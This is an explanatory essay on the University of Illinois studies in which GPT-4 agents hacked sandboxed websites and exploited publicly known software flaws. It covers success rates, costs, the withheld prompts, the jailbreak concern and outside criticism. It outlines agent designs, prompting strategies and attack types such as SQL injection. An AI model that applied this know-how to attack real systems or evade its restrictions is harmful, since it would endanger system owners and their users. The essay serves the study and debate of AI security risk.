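# Why Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois withheld details of its AI hacking agents

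## The 2024 experiments with GPT-4 hacking agents

In February 2024, five computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), including Professor Daniel Kang, reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could break into test websites without human help. In April, four of the five reported that a similar agent could exploit real, publicly known flaws in open-source software. They described both agents in outline but withheld the prompts, which they offered to other researchers on request.

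Kang's earlier research aimed to make machine-learning analytics easy for scientists to use. Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, quotes Kang as saying that the first version of ChatGPT prompted him to turn to security because it was going to be "a big deal for nonexperts". GPT-4 was the most capable model of its day but is now long outdated. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers used a later model to find undocumented flaws in the Chrome browser, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

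A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. It becomes an LLM agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), and lets it choose each action based on the results of the last. For example, the model requests a web page, the surrounding software fetches the page and returns its contents, and the model picks a form to try. This cycle repeats without human intervention. A person provides the prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of a run.

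A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse software. One definition in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is an error in software that permits or causes unintended behaviour. An exploit is the code or steps that take advantage of the flaw. The CVE Program's *About CVE* says the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed flaw. Each record contains a short public entry, the CVE description, which identifies the affected product and roughly outlines the flaw but often doesn't explain how to exploit it.

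A one-day vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw that the owner of the targeted system has not yet patched. Verizon's researchers put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days in their 2026 report, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Nearly a third of the breaches they studied began with an exploited vulnerability, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

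The UIUC group ran almost all of its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a system where an attack works as it would on the real one but harms nobody.

### The website study

In the first study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up working test sites, each backed by a database, and planted 15 vulnerabilities. They rated four easy, six medium and five hard. Most were of a few well-known types. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a form, such as a login form. In cross-site scripting, the attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending an unintended request.

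The agent had a browser without a visible window, a terminal and a Python interpreter. It could also consult six documents about web hacking, which the researchers had taken unaltered from the public internet and checked for instructions specific to their test sites. OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents on its models, handled the planning. The researchers said the agent could be built in as few as 85 lines of code. Their best prompt encouraged the model to be creative, to follow promising strategies to the end and to try something else when one failed. They added this because early agents tended to give up on good ideas or get stuck on bad ones.

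Each vulnerability had a goal, such as stealing private user data. Each model got five attempts at each vulnerability, and an attempt counted as a success if the agent reached the goal within ten minutes, the time limit of OpenAI's service. Nobody told the model which flaw to look for, only to hack the website, a phrase that Chris Rohlf, writing on the blog Root Cause, found strangely imprecise.

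Kang's group tested ten models. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities at least once (73.3%) and succeeded in 42.7% of individual attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, exploited only one, a simple SQL injection. The eight open models, whose weights anyone could download, exploited none, and many could not use the tools at all. The best of them, OpenChat 3.5, targeted the right kind of flaw in about a quarter of its attempts but could not use the website's responses to complete the attack.

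GPT-4's better runs took many steps. One attack on a database took an average of 44 actions, or 38 excluding backtracking. The agent also completed a hard variant of that attack in which the server returned no error messages, so it had to work out the database's structure with almost no feedback.

When Fang and colleagues then removed either the six documents or the detailed prompt, GPT-4 solved none of the hard vulnerabilities and few of the medium ones. Removing the documents reduced performance more. With components removed, the success rate fell as low as 13%. The prompt and the choice of documents, which the researchers declined to publish, therefore accounted for much of the agent's success.

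The researchers also tried the agent on live websites. They picked about 50 that looked old and possibly unmaintained, leaving out static sites and others unlikely to be vulnerable. GPT-4 found a cross-site scripting flaw on one of them. The site held no personal information, so the researchers saw no concrete harm in the flaw. They tried to contact the site's creator without success, and they did not name the site. One find in 50 hand-picked sites is a much weaker result than 11 in 15, but it shows that the agent could work outside a laboratory.

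### Pass at 5

The 73.3% is a "pass at 5" score, the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts succeeds. Such measures come from research on code-writing models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

Repeated attempts help this much because an agent fails on this measure only if all five attempts fail. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is about 67%.

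Fang and colleagues prefer the pass-at-k measure because an attacker needs to get in only once. That argument is fair for hacking, more so than for most other work. Chen and colleagues point out that a pass-at-k score assumes someone can pick the good attempt out of the bad ones. A programmer with a hundred candidate programs may not be able to do that, but a hacker trying to steal a password can generally tell whether an attempt has produced it.

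The score does conceal how unevenly the successes fell. GPT-4's record on each vulnerability was as follows.

| Successes in five attempts | Vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Simple SQL injection; cross-site request forgery |
| 4 | Cross-site scripting; password guessing; SQL union attack (reading other tables in a database) |
| 3 | Local file inclusion (running files already on the server) |
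| 2 | Template injection; malicious file upload |
| 1 | Cross-site scripting through a webhook; server-side request forgery; SQL union attack without error messages |
| 0 | Authorization bypass; JavaScript attacks; SQL injection with an unusual payload; scripting and request forgery combined |

These add up to 32 successes in 75 attempts, which gives the 42.7% success rate. If the agent had had a 42.7% chance on every vulnerability, it would have exploited about 94% of them within five attempts. The actual figure was 73.3% because the agent was reliable on a few standard attacks and failed every attempt on four others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the general point in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an average over tasks cannot show how success rates vary from task to task.

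The count of 11 solved vulnerabilities is best treated as approximate, because the agent solved three of them only once in five tries. If its true chance of success on each of those three was 20% per try, it would solve all three again in only about 30% of repeat experiments. Some of the four failures may also have been bad luck. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that a pass-at-k score calculated from only k attempts "can have high variance".

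A stricter test counts only the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited in all five attempts. In the website study, that was two of 15, or 13%. Gaps between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time are common with agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested an agent that solved 34.4% of software repair tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. Failed attempts matter less to an attacker than to an employer, but they still cost money, and on a live site they might alert whoever runs it. Fang and colleagues measured the cost but not the risk of detection.

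### The one-day study

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) describes the group's earlier test sites as toys. The group now set out to test an agent on flaws in software that people actually use.

Kang's group looked for flaws it could reproduce in a sandbox. This ruled out closed-source products and many open-source ones, where the CVE description was too thin or the software no longer ran. Fourteen of the 15 flaws chosen came from the CVE catalogue. The other, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper and exploits the way some online shops handle simultaneous database requests. Attackers had once used a form of it against a cryptocurrency exchange, causing $50 million in damages. The set covered websites, Python packages and software for managing containers (the sealed-off environments in which companies run programs), and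 eight of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. The set was not a random sample of the catalogue, and flaws that a small team can reproduce from public information may also be easier for an agent to exploit.

The agent was again simple, at 91 lines of code. It could use a browser, a terminal, web search and a code interpreter, create and edit files, and look up the CVE description of the flaw it was meant to exploit. It was built with ReAct, a published framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The prompt was 1,056 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) long.

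With that description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (86.7%) at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of single attempts. The other nine models, the same ones as before, scored zero. So did ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source tools that security testers use to scan for known flaws. However, the researchers could not run these tools on several of the vulnerabilities, and they note that neither tool can carry out an exploit autonomously. GPT-4 failed on a web application whose menus the agent could not navigate and on a flaw whose detailed description was in Chinese, which the researchers suspect confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

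A model might do well on published flaws because its training data described them. Fang and colleagues therefore separately counted the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of them (82%), so having descriptions of the flaws in its training data cannot explain the result.

The paper gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 6 November 2023, which looks like a mistake. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, reported that a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, launched that day, but OpenAI said its knowledge ran only to April 2023. The token prices in the paper also match GPT-4 Turbo's. If that was the model, the mistake slightly lowered the agent's score on flaws disclosed after the cutoff. An April cutoff would add two flaws from July 2023 to the 11 from 2024 already counted, making the score 11 out of 13.

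Kang's group then withheld the CVE description, so that the agent had to find the flaw before it could exploit it. With five attempts at each vulnerability, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one vulnerability. It identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but could exploit only one of them. It took almost as many actions per run, averaging 21 without the description and 24 with it. The group suspected that the agent failed because it usually settled on one type of attack and kept trying variations of it. They thought a separate planning component, or helper agents assigned to different attacks, would improve its performance.

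The drop is striking because GPT-4 had no description of the flaws in the website study either, yet it exploited 11 of 15. The most likely explanation is that the test sites contained textbook flaws and most of the real software did not. Kang's group concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. This evidence suggests that in early 2024 the risk from such an agent was mostly in the period between a flaw's disclosure and its patch.

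### What the attacks cost

Fang and colleagues estimated the cost of a successful attack by dividing the average cost of a run by the share of runs that succeeded. In the website study, a run cost $4.189 in OpenAI fees and 42.7% of runs succeeded, which works out to $9.81 per website. In the one-day study, a run cost $3.52, nearly all of it for the text the agent read, such as web pages and terminal logs. With 40% of runs succeeding, that works out to $8.80 per exploit.

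Both figures are averages over easy and hard targets. By the same calculation, a vulnerability that GPT-4 exploits once in five attempts would cost about $21 to exploit. GPT-4 never exploited four of the vulnerabilities, at any amount spent in the experiment.

The comparison with human labour is rougher. The researchers assumed an analyst earning $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour. For websites, they did several of the hacks themselves and guessed that checking for one vulnerability takes 20 minutes and that the analyst would need five attempts. The resulting 100 minutes of work would cost about $80, eight times the agent's cost. For one-day vulnerabilities, they assumed 30 minutes and no failed attempts, which comes to $25, or 2.8 times the agent's cost. Much of the difference between the two ratios comes from the assumed number of attempts. If the analyst needed only one 20-minute attempt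 per website, the cost would be about $17, less than twice the agent's.

The cost estimates for the agent also leave out the time spent building it and, in the one-day study, checking by hand whether each exploit had worked. The researchers offered the estimates only as a guide to trends. They expected the gap between agent and human costs to widen, since anyone can run many copies of an agent at once and the price of GPT-3.5 had fallen more than threefold in a year.

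## What the authors withheld and the reasons they gave

In the two 2024 papers, Fang and colleagues explained most of how the agents worked. They named the software they had built on, listed the agents' tools and reported how little code they had needed. They withheld the exact wording of the prompts and did not publish the code or a full log of any run.

### What each paper contains

Both agents ran on LangChain, an open-source toolkit for connecting language models to other software. The papers cover the rest of the work unevenly.

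| | Website agent (February) | One-day agent (April) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | LangChain with OpenAI's Assistants API | LangChain's version of ReAct, with the Assistants API |
| Tools | Full list | Full list |
| Code | Length only: as few as 85 lines | Length only: 91 lines, including debugging and logging |
| Prompt | A summary; full text on request | A summary and the length, 1,056 tokens; full text on request |
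| Reading matter | Subjects of the six web documents, but not their titles | No fixed set; the agent had web search and the CVE descriptions |
| Vulnerabilities | Type, difficulty and a short description of each, but not the test sites | Description of each, with CVE numbers for 14 of the 15 |
| Results | Success rate for each vulnerability | Overall success rates, the two failures and the average number of actions for each vulnerability |
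| Run logs | None; summaries of a few runs | None; summaries of a few runs |

Fang and colleagues explain only some of these omissions. In the website paper, they say they will not publicly release the detailed steps needed to reproduce the work. In the one-day paper, they say they withheld the prompt, but they don't discuss the code or the logs. Many computer science papers omit code or logs for reasons unrelated to safety, so some of the missing items may not have been withheld as a precaution.

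It is odd that the group withheld the six documents, because all of them came from the public web and the paper gives their subjects: one covers web hacking in general, two cover SQL injection, two cover cross-site scripting and one covers server-side request forgery (tricking a server into making requests for the attacker). Withholding them hid only which titles the group chose. The same paper includes the form of the code that GPT-4 had to write to read a file from a server through a template flaw. The group evidently worried less about individual attack techniques, which are easy to look up, than about the method that got GPT-4 to use them unaided.

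The terms for requesting the withheld material were loose. In February, Fang and colleagues offered the prompt and other "specific details" to researchers, without defining who counted as a researcher. In April, they said only that they would make the prompt available on request. They set no conditions on sharing the material further, described no vetting and gave no date for public release. This can keep a prompt away from a casual attacker, but one careless recipient could leak it.

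### The reasons in February and in April

Fang and colleagues conceded in the website paper's closing impact statement that criminals could use the results to hack real websites. They argued that finding out what agents can do was still important, and that ethical hackers commonly study vulnerabilities and publish what they find. Security researchers also commonly describe an overall method without releasing the code or detailed instructions, so that others have a chance to put protections in place. The group said it was doing the same because "the potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits". It had told OpenAI about the findings before publication but mentioned no request from the company. As far as the February paper shows, the researchers made the decision themselves.

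Fang and colleagues give different reasons in the April paper. They again disclosed their findings to OpenAI first, and they report that OpenAI explicitly asked them not to release the prompts to the broader public. This request already appears in the first version of the paper, dated 11 April 2024. Fang and colleagues add that many papers on advanced machine learning and on security leave out details for ethical reasons, citing the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and conclude that withholding the prompts is in line with best practices. They still say that they withheld the prompt "for ethical reasons", but they do not repeat their February judgement that the harms of release outweigh the benefits.

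OpenAI's request therefore cannot be the documented reason for the February decision. It doesn't explain the missing code in April either, because it covered only the prompts.

### How much the missing parts mattered

The best evidence for withholding details is that the website agent did much worse when the group removed its documents or its detailed prompt. Fang and colleagues report that without both, GPT-4 did only about as well as GPT-3.5. They don't specify which components were missing when the success rate fell to 13%. If that is a pass-at-5 score, the agent exploited two vulnerabilities, down from 11. Someone who had only the 85 lines of code would have had a far weaker agent than the one in the paper.

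But the experiment compares the group's materials with no documents and a less detailed prompt. A real attacker would have been better off, because anyone who read the paper knew to supply documents on a few named subjects and to write a prompt that encourages creativity, persistence and a change of strategy after failure. A competent programmer could have drafted such a prompt in an afternoon and tested it for about $4 a run.

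The published results don't show how well a homemade version would have worked. Fang and colleagues refer to their "best-performing prompt", which implies that they tried others, but they give no scores for the others. Withholding this one protected very little if most sensible prompts did nearly as well, and more if small changes in wording made a large difference. The 13% figure is best read as an upper limit on how much secrecy could have hindered an attacker.

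The evidence is weaker for the one-day agent, because the group didn't test it without its detailed prompt. Removing the CVE description crippled the agent and had the largest effect measured in that study, but nobody could sensibly have withheld that description, since it is public and defenders need it.

Fang and colleagues' agent appeared to perform substantially better than the one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a study by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt explained most of the difference, but wrote that they couldn't be sure because the details of the other agent were not public.

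This guess supports the group's case for secrecy, since a prompt that accounts for a large gap between two agents is worth keeping from criminals. It also shows a drawback of secrecy, because Kang's group had run into the same obstacle that it was creating for its own readers. The group does not list this drawback in either of its ethics statements, and in the February statement it does not say which benefits of release it had weighed against the harms.

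One such benefit is that defenders could have run the agent against their own systems before an attacker did. But in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), Kang says he is not sure the case studies will help anyone work out how to stop threats. He advises organisations to follow security best practices, which they can do without seeing the prompt.

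Kang also told Dark Reading that the agent could not yet do anything a human expert couldn't. If so, publishing the prompt would have most helped less skilled people and anyone who wanted to attack many targets cheaply. An expert could write a prompt or work without the agent. Withholding the prompt therefore made sense mainly as an obstacle to novices. It was a modest obstacle, because a novice would also have had to write the code.

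### The comparison with coordinated disclosure

The February statement relies on the customs of security research, where researchers usually withhold details to give someone time to fix a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, generally gave vendors 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University generally gave them 45. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely while its customers knew nothing about it.

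Kang's group followed this custom for the flaw that its agent found on a live website. Fang and colleagues withheld the site's identity only until they could disclose the flaw. They gave no end point for withholding the prompts, and it is hard to say what one would have been.

OpenAI was the closest equivalent to a vendor, and the obvious fix was for it to stop its models from carrying out attacks. Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service did not block the hacking at the time. They expected that attackers could get around any future block with jailbreaks, which are techniques for making a model ignore its restrictions. They also wrote that no existing defence could prevent language models from producing harmful content. By their reasoning, a block would not have made the prompts safe to publish.

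Patching the target software doesn't provide an end point either. Fang and colleagues explain that flaws typically enter the CVE catalogue after the vendor has released a patch. The owner of each system still has to install it, and some never do.

The group could have made a better argument from the same custom. An agent that reliably turns CVE descriptions into working attacks supplies the steps those descriptions leave out, for many flaws at once. Publishing its prompt would be more like releasing a tool for making exploits than publishing one exploit, and there is no single patch to wait for before releasing such a tool.

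Even so, custom in the field allows withholding but doesn't require it, and security researchers do publish tools that criminals can use. Metasploit, one of the two scanners that the group compared with its agent, is free to download and comes with working exploits for known flaws. Fang and colleagues describe such scanners as common tools of both malicious and ethical hackers.

A fixed release date would have been a reasonable compromise, because the withheld details were quickly losing their value. Kang said the group had done most of its testing in January 2024 and more advanced models had come out since, according to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024). He thought those models might manage the same tasks. A better model probably needs less coaching, so a prompt written to stop GPT-4 from giving up too early is unlikely to be much use to an attacker in late 2026.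 The terms the group set in 2024 would still keep that prompt unpublished.

### OpenAI's request

OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold the prompts, which gave them a reason to do so whether or not they were right about the danger. Axios reported that the request was meant to keep bad actors from replicating the experiment. OpenAI did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

OpenAI's public response to the research was brief and did not mention the prompts. A spokesperson told Adams that the company did not want people to use its tools for malicious purposes and was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse. The spokesperson also thanked the researchers for sharing their work. The public account of OpenAI's request therefore comes mostly from the researchers' own writing.

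Kang's group had a practical reason to agree. Kang told Axios that the experiments technically broke GPT-4's terms of service, and OpenAI could have banned the researchers from using the model. He also said the company had been responsive to their reports, and nothing in his account suggests that it threatened them. Still, researchers who depend on a company's tolerance to study its product are not in a strong position to refuse its requests. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in keeping instructions for misusing its best model private. Its request explains well why the group withheld the prompts in April, but it is weak evidence that the prompts were dangerous.

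### The GPT-3 precedent

Fang and colleagues chose a poor example to show that withholding is normal. OpenAI withheld the trained GPT-3 model, but the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown and colleagues (2020), describes the model's architecture and training data in some detail. An appendix shows how Brown and colleagues phrased the tasks they gave the model, which is close to what Kang's group withheld.

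When OpenAI began offering access to its models through a paid service in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not making them freely available. Selling access would help pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and a service would make it easier to respond to misuse. Only the third reason resembles the argument Kang's group made.

GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, would have been a closer precedent. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version, citing concerns about malicious use. It then released larger and larger versions while it watched for abuse, and published the full model that November. This precedent supports withholding on ethical grounds, but unlike the UIUC papers, it ended in a release.

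### Kang's proposal for two tiers of access

Kang's main suggestion for reducing the risk was a "two-tiered approach" to the models, which he told Adams might work. The public would get a limited model that could not perform the harmful tasks, and authorised developers would get one that was "a bit more uncensored". He also said he had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff and hoped the research would inform their decisions. Policymakers and staff needed to know that GPT-4 could carry out attacks, and the papers established this without the full prompts.

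Restricting the model would have been more effective than restricting the prompt. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4 could do much hacking, and OpenAI controlled access to it. A criminal with GPT-4 could have written their own prompt, but the group's prompt would have been useless without a capable model.

The proposal has its own limits. Someone has to decide which developers to trust, and the public tier has to withstand jailbreaks, but Fang and colleagues thought no defence could reliably stop them. A company also cannot restrict access to a model once anyone can download its weights, and they expected open models to become capable of hacking websites with further tuning.

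OpenAI later moved in the direction Kang had suggested. It planned a trusted partner system that would let only known groups use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. By then its models were improving quickly at hacking exercises. GPT-5 had scored 27% on one test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later.

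## Criticism of the results and what could not be checked

The security researcher Chris Rohlf made the most detailed criticism of the two 2024 papers, replying to the website study in February and the one-day study in April. He assumed the authors had acted in good faith, but he thought they claimed more than they had demonstrated and that nobody could check their claims without the missing code, prompts and logs. Kang's group does not seem to have answered him directly and does not cite him in its later papers, though some of its later experiments are relevant to his objections.

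### Comparison with ordinary hacking tools

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, complained that the website study had no baseline. Security testers already had sqlmap, a program that finds and exploits SQL injection flaws, and Burp, a toolkit for testing websites. Such tools can succeed by brute force. A website that receives a malformed request usually returns an error and keeps running, so a tool can send hundreds of variants until one works. For years, sqlmap had automated even the attack on a database that returned no error messages, which was one of GPT-4's most impressive successes.

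Rohlf estimated that the agent needed about as many actions as a traditional tool, or perhaps slightly fewer. He did not run a tool himself, and he had to assume that each action was one web request. Running a tool such as sqlmap on the 15 test sites would have settled the question, but the group had not published the sites.

Two months later, Fang and colleagues included the scanners ZAP and Metasploit in the one-day study, and both scored zero. The comparison was weak because the scanners were not suited to some of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and the group did not report how many flaws it ran them on. The group also listed Burp as a common scanner but did not test it. Its next study covered only websites, which suit scanners better, and ZAP and Metasploit again exploited nothing. That is better evidence that GPT-4 could do things these two programs could not, but the group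 still did not test sqlmap alone.

A later experiment by the same group partly supports Rohlf. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested a team of agents equipped with sqlmap on 40 critical flaws in web applications. When the agents had no description of the flaw, 68% of their successful attacks read a protected database, which the researchers attributed to sqlmap. In one run, sqlmap found the weak point, but the supervising agent told its SQL specialists to write their own attack. The specialists failed 12 times, then went back to sqlmap and extracted the data. Much of the agents' value evidently came from operating existing tools, though a criminal would still benefit from not having to operate them personally.

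### Unknown test sites and 50 live ones

Rohlf also objected that readers could not judge how hard the test sites were. The group had not said what language the sites used, how complex they were or which default protections were on. For example, GPT-4 succeeded every time at cross-site request forgery, but in the simplest case a tester can spot that flaw just by noticing that a form lacks a secret token.

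In the group's summary of one run, GPT-4 read source code to learn how a page built its database query. Rohlf took this to mean that the agent could see the site's code, which outsiders usually cannot do with a custom website. With a full log of the run, readers could check where the code came from.

Rohlf gave more weight to the agent finding only one flaw across about 50 live websites. That is fair, but he went too far in calling the flaw unexploitable, since the group had said only that it saw no concrete harm. His complaint that the success rates were low for a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train is also weak, because an attacker pays only for the runs.

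### Whether the one-day agent copied known exploits

The April reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), raises the more serious objection that the agent could search the web. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and often the first result on Google. Most were a few lines long. One, for a ticket reservation system, seemed to require only requesting a web address and reading a secret key from the reply. He concluded that GPT-4 was probably combining existing material.

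Maruccia's news report, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, fits this suspicion. Maruccia writes that the agent needed the full CVE description and further information from the links in it. But the report confuses one-day flaws with zero-day ones, so it is not strong evidence.

Copying cannot easily explain every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, so it succeeded on at least two for which Rohlf found no public exploit. One of these was ACIDRain, the attack on online shops. For this attack, the agent had to place a test order, note the fields it would need, and write and run Python code to send competing requests. Even so, GPT-4's training data may have included the 2017 paper on ACIDRain.

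The group's own test without CVE descriptions does not settle the question either, because removing the description took away both an explanation of the flaw and the words the agent would need to search for an exploit. Performance fell sharply, but that could be because GPT-4 needed the technical details or because it needed somebody else's exploit.

In what he considered a fair test, Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. That detail was the number of a leaked file handle, which suggests that the flaw was the one in runc, a program for running containers. Rohlf described one failure, apparently on one flaw. He did not report his prompt, how many times he tried or whether GPT-4 could run commands, so his trial is as hard to check as the study he was criticising. The ability to run commands matters because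 an agent with a terminal, unlike a chatbot, can test guesses at a missing number.

Rohlf also questioned the group's explanation of the agent's two failures. Fang and colleagues had suggested that a description in Chinese confused the agent on one flaw, but GPT-4 gave a detailed explanation of that flaw and the sample code when Rohlf asked it about the same advisory. He suspected that a better browser connection would have fixed the other failure, but he could not verify this without the group's code.

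### Three meanings of "exploit"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "exploit", which can cover three abilities. An agent might run a published exploit, write one from a description of a flaw, or find and exploit an unknown flaw.

The one-day study is good evidence that GPT-4 could carry out published exploits, and Rohlf accepts this as a real use of the model. GPT-4 sometimes did more than copy an exploit. One successful attack on a WordPress plugin took 100 actions, 70 of which were spent navigating the site.

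The study is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could build exploits from descriptions. The run logs could settle most of this, because they would show whether the agent opened a page containing an exploit before it attacked. Failing that, the group could have repeated the test with web search turned off, preferably on flaws with no public exploit. Readers would also need the prompt to check it for extra hints.

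On finding unknown flaws, the one-day study is mostly negative. The website study looks better, but nobody else could inspect its test sites.

Later agents have shown that language models can build exploits, though this doesn't establish what GPT-4 did in early 2024. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave two agents a flaw with no public exploit in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. Both agents studied the source code, debugged, and used trial and error to work out how to read and change the program's memory. Heelan published the code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw output, so sceptics can check what the agents did. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, September 2026) relays a first-hand account of agents that found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available.

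### The zero-day study

The group's best answer to the web-search objection was an experiment in which the agents had to find the flaws themselves. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, preprint, June 2024) used website flaws disclosed after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended. The flaws were already public, but the agents received no descriptions of them. The researchers "manually ensured" that the agents did not look the flaws up, but did not explain how.

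The researchers replaced the single agent with a team, as they had proposed in the one-day study. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager assigned work to six other agents: four specialists in different kinds of attack, one that operated ZAP, and a generalist. Each of the six had a browser, a terminal and general documents about hacking.

In one run on the website software flusity-CMS, the cross-site scripting specialist agent stopped early on its first attempt. On its second attempt it found a flaw other than the one in the CVE catalogue, and on its third it exploited the catalogued one. The request forgery specialist agent then exploited another catalogued flaw in the same software.

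The results in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, changed between the preprint and the version published in March 2026.

| | June 2024 preprint | March 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | 15 stated, 14 listed | 14 |
| Team's pass at 5 | 53% | 42% |
| Team's success rate on single attempts | 33.3% in the results, 18% in the cost estimate | 18% |
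| Team's pass at 5 compared with a single agent, neither given a description | 2.7 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| ZAP and Metasploit | 0% | 0% |
| sqlmap | Left out because of a ten-minute time limit | Available to the SQL injection agent |

Zhu and colleagues do not explain the fall from 53% to 42%. They dropped two of the listed flaws, in WPZest and Reportico, and added flaws in Dolibarr and Zabbix that the group had already reproduced for CVE-Bench. They also added a rule that they must be able to exploit every flaw by hand, and noted that some flaws cannot be reproduced once the old software is unavailable. That may be why they dropped the WPZest and Reportico flaws.

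This swap could account for the whole change in score, since 53% is eight flaws out of 15 and 42% is about six out of 14. Eight successes would become six if the team had exploited both of the dropped flaws but not the two new ones or the unlisted fifteenth. This is a guess, because neither version gives a full list of the flaws the team exploited. Access to sqlmap should, if anything, have raised the score.

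The apparent fall on single attempts is probably the correction of a mistake in the 33.3% figure. Fang and colleagues reported that the team did 4.5 times as well as the single agent on this measure. If the team succeeded 18% of the time, the single agent's rate would be 4%, or three successes in 75 runs. A team rate of 33.3% would mean 25 successes in 75 runs, and no whole number of successes for the single agent gives a ratio of 4.5. A published table of runs would have made such a mistake easy to spot.

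If the agents really did not look anything up, even the lower score means that GPT-4 could find and exploit some real website flaws without an exploit to copy. It still relied on the supplied documents, and its score fell when the group removed them. When Zhu and colleagues tried o3, a later OpenAI model, it scored 36%, and in 30% of its attempts it copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website. Rohlf was right to worry about copying, although these documents were general teaching material.

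### What the agents were told

Other researchers still disagree about what was in the prompts. Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, questions the "zero-day" label because the flaws were public, and claims that the group gave its agents the official CVE descriptions. The label is loose, but the claim about the descriptions is probably wrong. Fang and colleagues tested an agent with the descriptions separately, for comparison. An agent told about the catalogued flusity-CMS flaw would also have had little reason to attack a different one first.

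The confusion may come from a line in the preprint about modifying the prompt for each vulnerability. Zhu and colleagues later explained that they had added necessary information such as a user account. They also outlined the prompts and named the documents in an appendix. But they withheld the prompts and code, again citing a request from OpenAI, so anyone who shares Henke's doubt has to rely on their account.

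In the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues say the one-day agent received the vulnerable endpoints (the web addresses to attack) as well as the description of the flaw. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues mentioned only the CVE description. The two accounts may be consistent, since some CVE descriptions name the endpoint. But if the researchers added endpoints themselves, the agent had more help than Fang and colleagues reported.

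In an interview with Gregory (2024), Shanchieh Yang, research director at the Rochester Institute of Technology's Global Cybersecurity Institute, wondered whether the agent had worked without human intervention. He also said the results depended on prompts that outsiders could not see.

Hints can greatly affect how often a model's attacks succeed. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) tested whether models could gain full control of Linux machines from an ordinary user account. High-level hints raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 33% to 66% in one set-up and from 66% to 83% in another.

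Because some details are unpublished, outsiders also cannot tell why the group's agent seemed to beat Google DeepMind's. Kang's group credited its prompt, but Google DeepMind had tested its agent on capture-the-flag exercises, which are training puzzles for hackers, so the difference may have come from the tasks. An outsider could have answered the question by running both agents on the same flaws, but neither group had published enough to make that possible.

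### How far the scores generalise

Yang also told Gregory that the 87% figure was an overstatement, and that as a reviewer he would reject the claim for generalising too much. Flaws in websites, databases, print servers and routers differ greatly, and 15 hand-picked examples cannot represent them all. Releasing the prompts would not have fixed this problem, because it required a better sample.

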